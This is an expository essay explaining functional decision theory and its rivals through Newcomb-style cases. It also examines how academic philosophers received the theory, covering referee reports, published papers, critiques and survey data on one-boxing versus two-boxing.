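# How academic philosophers received functional decision theory, and whether their verdict is a fair test

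## What functional decision theory says

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an account of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational, given what an agent believes and values. It is much older than FDT and is studied mostly in philosophy departments. By 2017, two theories had divided the field for some forty years.

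Alignment researchers and the wider circle around the online forum LessWrong took functional decision theory (FDT) seriously. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "the main LessWrong-style decision theory". Academic decision theorists mostly did not take it seriously. Wolfgang Schwarz, after refereeing a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, called some of its recommendations "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Nearly all the experts think FDT is mistaken, according to a June 2026 essay, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. Both groups care about the same question, and what their disagreement shows depends largely on what the theory says.

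### Newcomb's problem

Much of the dispute goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast what the agent will do. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents are now fixed, and the agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

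| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction. If she takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 99% chance that box B is empty, so two-boxing is worth only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

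Now suppose she holds the contents of the boxes fixed, reasoning that nothing she does can change them. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Philosophers say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing because it is better whether box B is full or empty.

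The predictor's accuracy, *q*, makes little difference. If the choice counts as evidence of what she predicted, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is barely above chance because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more even if the predictor never errs. The two sides disagree about which calculation to use, and the predictor's track record can't settle that.

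Two-boxers know that one-boxers tend to leave with more money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming would develop a disposition to one-box, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place.

### Three theories, three formulas

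Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish the two. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if determining the output of the mathematical function that one's decision computes, everywhere that function is computed.

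Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put all three into a common form. An agent who has observed *x* should pick the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$\mathcal{EU}(a)=\sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\cdot \mathcal{U}(o_j)$$

Here the *o*'s are the possible outcomes, *U* gives the value of each to the agent, and *P* gives the probability of each in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a*. The philosophers in this debate accept the multiplying and adding but disagree about the hooked arrow, that is, about what an agent should imagine when she imagines doing *a*.

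An EDT agent imagines learning that she did *a*, and updates her beliefs in the ordinary way:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a\right)$$

*V* is the utility she ends up with, 𝔼 stands for its expected value, and "argmax" means "the act for which this is largest". In Newcomb's problem, the formula gives the same result as the calculation that treats her choice as evidence, so she one-boxes.

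Critics of updating say it confuses what an act indicates with what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she simply were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. CDT and FDT both try to base decisions on the second kind of reasoning.

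A CDT agent therefore needs more than a set of probabilities. She also needs a graph *G* whose arrows run from causes to effects. To imagine doing *a*, she uses an operation called "do", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. She sets the variable for her act to *a*, recomputes everything downstream of it along the arrows, and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\right)$$

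The agent's act does not causally affect the contents of box B, so their probability stays at *p* whichever act she imagines, and she takes both boxes.

FDT keeps this machinery and moves the point at which the agent intervenes. Her graph now has an extra variable, which stands for the output of her decision function when it runs on her own beliefs and observations. She sets that variable and lets the change spread:

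$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\right)\right)$$

The underlining marks the expression inside the brackets as a name for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. She can use this name in her model without knowing the answer in advance. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from this variable to her act and another to the predictor's forecast, because the predictor made the forecast by working out what the function would return. If she sets the output to "one-box", box B is 99% likely to be full and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to "two-box", box B is 1% likely to be full and her expected payoff is $11,000. These are the EDT agent's figures, but the FDT agent reaches them by a procedure much closer to CDT's. Levinstein and Soares summarize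 the procedure as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action" in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper that the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020.

One worry is that an FDT agent who understands this will be almost sure that box B is full, and will then be tempted to take the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine taking both boxes, she would have to imagine her function returning "two-box", and in that scenario box B is probably empty. When she imagines acting differently, she imagines an accurate forecast of her act being different too, but she does not believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

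A less conspicuous difference between the last two formulas matters more for the odd cases below. A CDT agent updates on what she observes, so her formula includes "Obs = *x*" as a fixed fact. The FDT formula omits that term. The observation appears only in the name of the variable, so a new observation changes *which* output an FDT agent takes herself to be choosing. She never rules out scenarios in which she would have seen something else.

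### Subjunctive dependence

All of this depends on the arrow from the decision function to the prediction, which is not causal. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Neither calculator affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, and they would agree even if the second were at the far end of the universe and designed by aliens. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. Errors aside, one system's behaviour could not differ unless the other's did too.

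The agent and the predictor are supposed to be like the calculators. The predictor has some model of the agent, whether a simulation or notes on scratch paper, and to the extent that the model is good, it returns what the agent's own deliberation returns. An imperfect model weakens the link without removing it, much as a stray cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator's display. The two-boxer's request to vary the act while holding the forecast fixed therefore looks strange to a defender of FDT, like asking what would follow if a working calculator showed 3159 for a sum that still came to 7336.

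Correlation alone does not qualify. Two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, may both happen to be pink, but if the Paris one had been green, the Tokyo one would still have been pink. Levinstein and Soares apply the same point to Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Her forecasts may be just as accurate as before, but they no longer depend on anyone's reasoning, so a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. Causal dependence does qualify, as a special case. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. FDT agents therefore take into account every connection that CDT agents do, as well as some that CDT agents ignore.

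The additions require an FDT agent to reason about impossibilities. The sum of 6288 and 1048 could not have been anything but 7336, and the output of a decision function is fixed in the same way. If the function returns "one-box" on a given input, it is logically impossible for it to return "two-box" on that input. Yet the agent has to weigh both options, so for at least one of them she must ask what would be the case if the function returned something it cannot return. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. They have well-developed theories of ordinary "what if" reasoning, such as reasoning about what would happen if one took the other road home, but no agreed theory of counterpossible reasoning, and critics doubt that FDT gives definite answers without one.

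Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They tried letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* decision function, which is possible, but this does not solve the problem. The predictor is forecasting the function the agent actually has, so she must still imagine the predictor responding as though that function behaved differently, which is impossible. Their working solution is to take as an input a graph that correctly shows what depends on the function's output, from which the formula yields an answer. Pearl has an account of how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has one for the logical arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Levinstein and Soares make much the same admission, and add that a full theory would also need a criterion for when two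 different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

### The standard cases

Newcomb's problem alone does not distinguish FDT from EDT. A few other cases do, and they recur throughout the debate. Dollar figures in these cases stand for how much the agent cares about each outcome.

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, a fatal cancer; only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke, because the two problems have the same structure: something outside the agent's control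 determines whether she gets the million, and she decides only about the thousand. An FDT agent does both, because the predictor's forecast depends on her decision function and the lesion does not. Her graphs of the two problems therefore differ, while a CDT agent's are alike. Yudkowsky had earlier supported the distinction with a thought experiment in which a CDT agent can sign binding contracts. She would gladly sign one to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, but would see no point in signing one never to smoke, so the problems differ somewhat even by CDT's standards.

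The example has other weaknesses. EDT has a well-known reply, the "tickle defence", on which the agent notices her craving, and smoking then tells her nothing further about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is badly confused and keep it for its historical importance. They put more weight on *the termite letter*, also called XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her, having resolved to send the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, but it would not affect whether it has them. EDT agents pay, while CDT and FDT agents do not.

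In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins reason alike and know it. A CDT agent defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so both get $1,000. EDT and FDT agents cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place.

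*Transparent-box Newcomb.* Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. CDT and EDT agents take both, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, since their choice gives no further evidence about what is in box B. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She chooses what her decision function returns on the input "full", and that output helped determine whether she would ever see box B full. Assuming that she would take both boxes if box B were empty, returning "one-box" has an expected value of $990,010 and returning "two-box" has an expected value of $11,000.

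*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but a more sympathetic story. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift in exchange for $1,000 on arrival in the city. He cannot enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares use the parallel to challenge readers who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes.

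In the predicted blackmail case, a blackmailer holds material that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When the blackmail letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because the blackmailer leaves alone agents whose function returns "refuse". If the blackmailer sometimes errs, the FDT agent compares the certain loss of $1,000 from being a payer with $1,000,000 times the chance of receiving a letter by mistake. The agent refuses as long as that chance is below one in a thousand, even after receiving a letter and knowing that the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

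*Death in Damascus*, from which the companion paper takes its title, is mainly a problem for CDT. Death, a perfect predictor, has already written down the city where he will collect the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo. Whichever city a CDT agent expects to choose, the other looks better. EDT and FDT agents reason that Death will be wherever they are, so they stay in Damascus and don't pay to flee.

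| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Do not pay | Do not pay | Pay |
| Predicted blackmail, letter received | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
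| Death in Damascus | No stable choice | Stay | Stay |

These are the verdicts of the plain version of each theory. Refined versions exist, including forms of EDT that recommend smoking and two-boxing. FDT's verdict differs from those of the other theories in the transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and the blackmail. In all three, the agent already knows how the prediction turned out. An agent who follows FDT still gives up something she could safely keep, because of what her decision function would have brought about in situations she is not in. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such agents earn more overall, which their critics dispute.

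### Where the theory came from

FDT had two immediate predecessors, both from the LessWrong circle. Wei Dai posted the outline of what became updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky wrote up his own timeless decision theory in 2010. *Newcomb's Problem*, an Alignment Forum entry, describes the timeless agent's causal model as containing a logical proposition about what her algorithm outputs, which underlies both her decision and the prediction of it. This proposition corresponds to the extra variable in the FDT formula. A UDT agent picks the policy, or rule from observations to acts, that looked best before she made any observation. An FDT agent similarly doesn't update on a full box or a blackmail letter. FDT is closer to UDT than its formula suggests, because Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They simplified it to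 single acts for the 2017 paper because they thought the difference mattered only in some problems with several agents. They also credit people outside their circle with similar ideas, among them the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. An AI organisation took up the subject because programs are easier to copy and predict than people are, so AI systems may often face real twins and predictors.

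## What the journals and the philosophers did with it

Academic philosophers encountered FDT in two papers. Yudkowsky and Soares submitted the first, a long paper from 2017, to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. Soares wrote the second, a defence of the theory, with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, and *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the field, published it in 2020. Drafts and a conference record document the second paper's history, but almost everything outsiders know about the first paper's rejection comes from one of its referees.

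### The rejected paper

The referee was Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory. In 2018 he published parts of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, without naming the journal. The paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and Schwarz recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after further major revisions. They rejected it instead, which he found understandable because serious problems remained. He does not mention any other referees, and the editors' reasons are known only through him.

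Schwarz normally keeps his reports private, but he made this one public because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers were slow to take up their theory. He called many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts gems, though he had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory. Published papers rarely convince him, so he did not treat his disbelief in FDT as a reason to reject the paper.

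Schwarz judged the paper by four standards: a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, position itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He found that it met only the first. That was still a real concession, because lacking a significant point is the only one of the four failings that authors can't fix by revising.

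Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that the paper slid between two things an FDT agent might imagine when she weighs an option. She might imagine performing the act, or she might imagine that FDT recommends it in problems like hers. Suppose she is looking at transparent boxes and can see that the right-hand one is empty. If she took only that box, she would get nothing, at least on the natural reading of that sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him to claim that she would get a million. It would have been more plausible to claim that the box would probably be full if FDT recommended taking it alone, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice.

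The first reading also made it unclear whether FDT was a new theory. Several causal decision theorists, including Robert Stalnaker and James Joyce, already define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, so on the first reading FDT would be a version of CDT with unusual assumptions about what would happen. That reading also doesn't fit the blackmail case, where refusing is supposed to be good because the letter probably never arrives, since an agent who gets no letter has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to use the second reading throughout and listed the passages they would need to change. Their formula for FDT already follows the second reading, so the problem was largely in the surrounding prose.

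Schwarz's complaints about scholarship were blunter. FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and Schwarz found no mention of either in the draft he refereed. The version now online does credit Gauthier with a similar idea, so either that draft was different or Schwarz meant that it left out that particular proposal.

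Schwarz called the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Yudkowsky and Soares faulted EDT for its verdicts in medical cases like the smoking lesion, although Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that if an EDT agent is certain she will do something, EDT tells her she must do it. Schwarz guessed that their reasoning was that an option with probability zero has an undefined expected utility, and that any number counts as greater than "undefined". Many philosophers of probability reject the first step, and he saw no reason to accept the second.

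Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored almost all of the detailed formulations of CDT and discussed only Judea Pearl's, which he thought comparatively sketchy. They also claimed that a CDT agent has to imagine something impossible, namely her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disputed this, arguing that when a CDT agent imagines taking one box, she can also imagine that her decision function returned "one box". If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares can no longer answer their critics by saying that CDT relies on impossible suppositions too.

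More generally, Schwarz thought they had misjudged their readers. They revisited well-known cases and wrote as if everyone agreed that CDT or EDT fails in them. Most causal decision theorists don't think CDT fails in those cases, and Schwarz knew of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, does fail.

Schwarz also did not believe Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they could easily adapt Joyce's representation theorem for CDT to FDT. Decision theorists often defend a theory with such a theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain basic constraints will choose as if maximising expected utility. Schwarz found that the claim conflicted with the theorem's first two conditions. Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act, and that the act occurs in the scenario she supposes. Supposing a mathematical falsehood arguably violates the first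 condition. The blackmail case violates the second, because an agent whose theory recommends refusing will usually receive no letter. Schwarz considered a representation theorem optional, and would not have pressed the point if Yudkowsky and Soares had not claimed to have one.

The report also objected to the theory itself, chiefly because it lacks an account of counterpossibles and because its agents' alleged success depends on how one measures success. Schwarz still thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. He thought the journal had rejected it mainly because the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", and he denied that the reason was the authors' being outsiders or breaking some obscure academic convention.

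His denial is compatible with a milder disadvantage. People outside a discipline are less likely to know which earlier theories a referee will expect to see, or which formulation of CDT its defenders take seriously. A journal could therefore apply the same standards to everyone and still reject outsiders more often.

### The paper that was published

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, circulated before the longer paper. In MIRI's April 2017 post *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, Soares answered questions an acquaintance had sent him about it. A version appeared at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May, with Soares as first author. *The Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in May 2020, at thirty pages and with Levinstein first. The change of order may mean nothing, since the new order is also alphabetical.

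*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from a problem that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Levinstein and Soares add dollar values to the problem. The agent values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and she dies if Death has picked the city she chooses.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

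Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay, and therefore 90% confident that Death is in Damascus. Staying then looks worth $100 and fleeing $899, so under CDT it seems she should flee. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying begins to look better.

Joyce says the agent should keep revising her opinions until they settle. If *p* is her probability of staying, then staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *p* − $1. When *p* is 0.5005, both options look worth $499.50, and Joyce permits either. Levinstein and Soares point out that this is strange, because the agent is sure to die wherever she goes and may still pay a dollar to die in Aleppo. Flipping a coin in her head does not help, because they stipulate that Death can predict that too.

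They then turn to a case adapted from Ahmed, in which the agent can also use a truly random coin. Death can't predict the coin, so using it gives her an even chance of survival, and she would seem foolish not to pay a good price for it. But under CDT, a fair coin that sends her to one city or the other is worth $499.50, exactly what she already thinks her position is worth without it. A CDT agent who has deliberated as Joyce recommends therefore won't pay anything for the coin. An FDT agent would pay almost $500, because she knows that if she simply chooses a city, Death will be there.

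"Cheating Death in Damascus" introduces a case called *Death on Olympus*, in which the agent can also climb Mount Olympus, and Death may have chosen to wait there. Climbing is "causally dominated", meaning that another option would serve her better wherever Death has gone, so no standard version of CDT can recommend it. But Death predicts perfectly, so the agent will meet him whatever she does. FDT recommends climbing because Olympus is the best of the three places to meet him.

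This gives Levinstein and Soares an advantage that Ahmed's case did not. A causal decision theorist can respond to an unstable case by refining the account of deliberation, as Joyce did, but such refinements never lead to a dominated act. A committed two-boxer can still reply that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is also a dominated act that tends to pay better, and that two-boxers have accepted this for decades. Levinstein and Soares are counting on readers to be less comfortable with that reply here. They chose unstable cases because they thought intuitions about them were less divided than those about Newcomb's problem.

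### Why one paper got in and the other did not

Both papers defend FDT, but neither gives an account of counterpossibles. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares leave that to future work, arguing that the theory's verdicts are clear enough in the cases they discuss. A leading journal accepted the paper without such an account, so the gap did not make FDT unpublishable, whatever it implies about the theory's truth.

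Yudkowsky and Soares announce a new theory of rationality in their title and then diagnose what is wrong with each of its rivals, whereas Levinstein and Soares start from decision instability, a difficulty that causal decision theorists already acknowledged and that an editor at their journal would have recognised at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists it as an open problem for CDT, and its bibliography includes two other papers on the subject from the same journal, by Brad Armendt in 2019 and David Barnett in 2022.

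Yudkowsky and Soares cited Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* as a case that CDT gets wrong, and Schwarz objected that most causal decision theorists would disagree. Levinstein and Soares also used Ahmed's argument, but only after working through the best available defence of CDT and its consequences. They first set out CDT in David Lewis's terms, then adopted Pearl's notation for convenience, and their introduction credited Gauthier and others with related ideas. Schwarz had asked for changes of this kind in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, though nothing shows that Levinstein and Soares had his report in mind.

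They also asked readers to accept less. Their introduction makes no claims about Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent boxes or predicted blackmail, where FDT disagrees with both older theories. It relies instead on cases where FDT agrees with one of them, such as the termite letter and the twin prisoner's dilemma. A reader could accept much of the argument without having to accept a verdict that both established camps reject.

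The tone softened over time. The workshop draft describes the counterexamples to CDT and EDT as "fatal", while the published abstract just calls them counterexamples. The anonymised manuscript's abstract also ends by noting that a full theory would need an account of logical counterfactuals. The published abstract omits this, so someone who reads only that abstract learns less about what remains unfinished.

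Levinstein, unlike Yudkowsky, was a professional philosopher, but it is hard to tell how much his authorship helped FDT get published. The surviving manuscript has its citations redacted, as is usual for anonymous review, so the referees may not have known whose work they were reading. Some could have guessed, since a signed version had been online since 2017. Levinstein's professional knowledge probably helped either way, because writing the paper required knowing what Joyce and Frank Arntzenius had written about instability and why a referee would care about it.

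Two submissions to two journals are too few to separate these influences, especially when the best journals reject nearly everything they receive. The outcomes are evidence against the idea that philosophers refused to consider FDT at all. They are weaker evidence that Schwarz was right about the longer paper, which never had the further revisions he asked for.

### MacAskill's critique

The other detailed response from an academic was *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford and a founder of the effective altruism movement, posted on LessWrong. He wrote it because the researcher Carl Shulman had suggested it as a quick way to explore why academic decision theorists and people in the LessWrong community disagreed about FDT. MacAskill counted himself among the academics but said he was "not much of a decision theorist".

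He observed that academics had said little about FDT in public, and knew of only one exception. He meant his note to fill part of that gap. He apologised for writing more sloppily than he would in a philosophy paper and for leaving out references, and warned that he would probably have no time to answer comments.

MacAskill meant the note as a sign of respect for the people who had developed FDT, but its conclusions were severe. He argued that the theory recommends options known to be worse, that it often gives no determinate verdict, and that the claim that its agents gain more utility is too vague to support it. He focused on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, but he had also read a revised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presented the theory better, and it had not persuaded him. Towards the end he sketched a different view that he thought kept some of FDT's appeal.

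The two fullest academic assessments of FDT are a blog post built around a referee report, and a note that its author called sloppy. According to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, academic philosophers have responded to the theory largely by writing papers that explain their reasoning. The two responses it recommends are these posts. Both are careful enough to deserve an answer, but neither is a journal article, and FDT's defenders have had few formal critiques to reply to.

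### Citations since 2020

Philosophers have noticed the published paper, but the main reference work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives FDT only one sentence in its entry on CDT, which covers work up to 2024. The sentence lists the theory among several responses to decision instability and says that Levinstein and Soares, whose name is misspelled "Suares", advance it "even though it permits one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem". This presents one-boxing as a drawback, although Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a large part of the theory's appeal. The entry gives no argument against the theory.

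More technical work has treated FDT as one position among others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies decision theories using causal graphs that also represent the mechanisms behind events, such as an agent's way of deciding. Such graphs naturally suit FDT, which is a theory about decision functions. The paper's bibliography lists both FDT papers and Wei Dai's original LessWrong post alongside work by Lewis, Joyce, Brian Skyrms and Ahmed.

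*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a more recent example by a defender of CDT, describes FDT as "an interesting alternative to both CDT and EDT" and then argues for smoking and two-boxing. It works through a series of problems, from an ordinary smoking lesion, which affects the agent's desires, to Newcomb's problem. In an intermediate case, the lesion affects the rule by which people decide. The paper argues that FDT should still recommend smoking there, even though FDT is about decision rules, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to the agent. If so, FDT and CDT must start to disagree later in the series.

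These examples show how some writers have used FDT, but they can't establish how often philosophers cite it. None of these writers treats the theory as crankery, and none adopts it. The last of the three works out what FDT implies in a new problem before disagreeing with it, as philosophers ordinarily do with a rival view.

### How many philosophers hold it

For several years, Levinstein was the obvious candidate for an academic adherent of FDT. A University of Illinois profile, written when he was an assistant professor there, called him a proponent of FDT "on some days". It also described a growing interest in AI alignment, so he was closer to MIRI's concerns than most of his colleagues. He is now an associate professor, and the recent publications on his current Illinois page include work on EDT and on decision theory more generally, but none has FDT in its title.

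In June 2026, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* counted only one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, who accepts FDT. The essay changed the number to "literally zero" after Levinstein replied that he had never believed FDT, though he thought it a fun view. He said that most of his confidence was in CDT when he and Soares wrote their paper. He now leans towards EDT because he finds Ahmed persuasive. He did not blame the essayist for the mistake, since he had co-written a paper arguing for FDT.

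His statement is better evidence of what he believes than a university profile, and the joke about "some days" hardly contradicts it. Philosophers often defend a position because they think it interesting and underexplored. Given his statement, the journal's acceptance of the 2020 paper shows that someone could argue for FDT to a professional standard, but not that both authors believed the conclusion.

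The figure of zero is less certain than it sounds. It comes from a hostile essay whose writer was unsure whether they counted as a philosopher, and it rests on familiarity with the field rather than a survey. It also leaves out people with similar views, such as Wolfgang Spohn, who has argued that causal decision theorists should one-box. Some of FDT's defenders say that a significant share of the accomplished philosophers now working at AI companies and independent research organisations accept a version of the theory, but they give no names or numbers, so this is hearsay too. There is no documented case of an academic decision theorist publicly saying they believe FDT.

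## The view that expert rejection counts against the theory

Most people who hear of FDT can't check whether the specialists' objections are sound, but they can see that the specialists object. Some critics think this is already a good reason to doubt the theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, the June 2026 essay that puts the number of academic adherents at zero, makes this case forcefully. Most of the essay attacks FDT directly. It mentions at the start that academics reject the theory, but argues from that rejection only in the conclusion.

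The writer borrows a rule of thumb from the blogger Scott Alexander that mainstream experts are usually wrong when they refuse to engage with a challenge and only call it "problematic", but usually right when they say it is incorrect and write papers explaining why. The writer thinks philosophers have responded to FDT more in the second way. On this account, they already knew of similar ideas and rejected them because the details were hard to fill in and the results did not survive scrutiny. Many laypeople who hear about decision theory adopt something like FDT, as do students in introductory philosophy courses.

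If FDT is wrong, it is easy to explain why it appeals more to newcomers than to experts. The idea is attractive at first, and its faults show up when people try to work it out in detail. If FDT is right, people who know almost nothing about the subject get the answer right and then abandon it as they study. That could happen, because a field can train its members into a mistake or discourage those who disagree, but anyone who sides with FDT should explain how it happened here.

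Academic philosophers also stand to gain from original work, since one who established a new theory of rational choice would become well known. Levinstein understood FDT well enough to defend it in a leading journal, but he does not believe it.

The argument rests on a modest general principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who learns that many of her "epistemic peers or superiors" (people at least as well placed to judge) disagree with her should probably become less confident. How much less depends on how those people reached their view.

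### Beginners and specialists

The best figures on philosophers' views concern Newcomb's problem rather than FDT. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about it in their PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. In the later survey, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The other 31% gave some other answer. These percentages leave out 714 people, 40% of the total, who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

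*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary by a convinced one-boxer, breaks the answers down by specialism. The table adds the 2009 figures.

| Survey and group | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18% | 16% |
| 2009, philosophy faculty | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2009, decision theory specialists | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| 2020, philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
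| 2020, decision theory specialists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, so the two years are not directly comparable. Within each year, though, specialists favour taking both boxes much more than other philosophers do, and the undergraduates split about evenly. This pattern is a milder version of the one in the essay.

FDT recommends taking one box, so a committed two-boxer has to reject it. About three quarters of the specialists therefore had a reason to reject FDT without reading anything by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their opinion is still evidence, but it adds little for someone who already knew that specialists favour two-boxing. The ten or so specialists who take one box are more interesting, because they agree with FDT about its best-known case and yet none is on record as accepting the theory.

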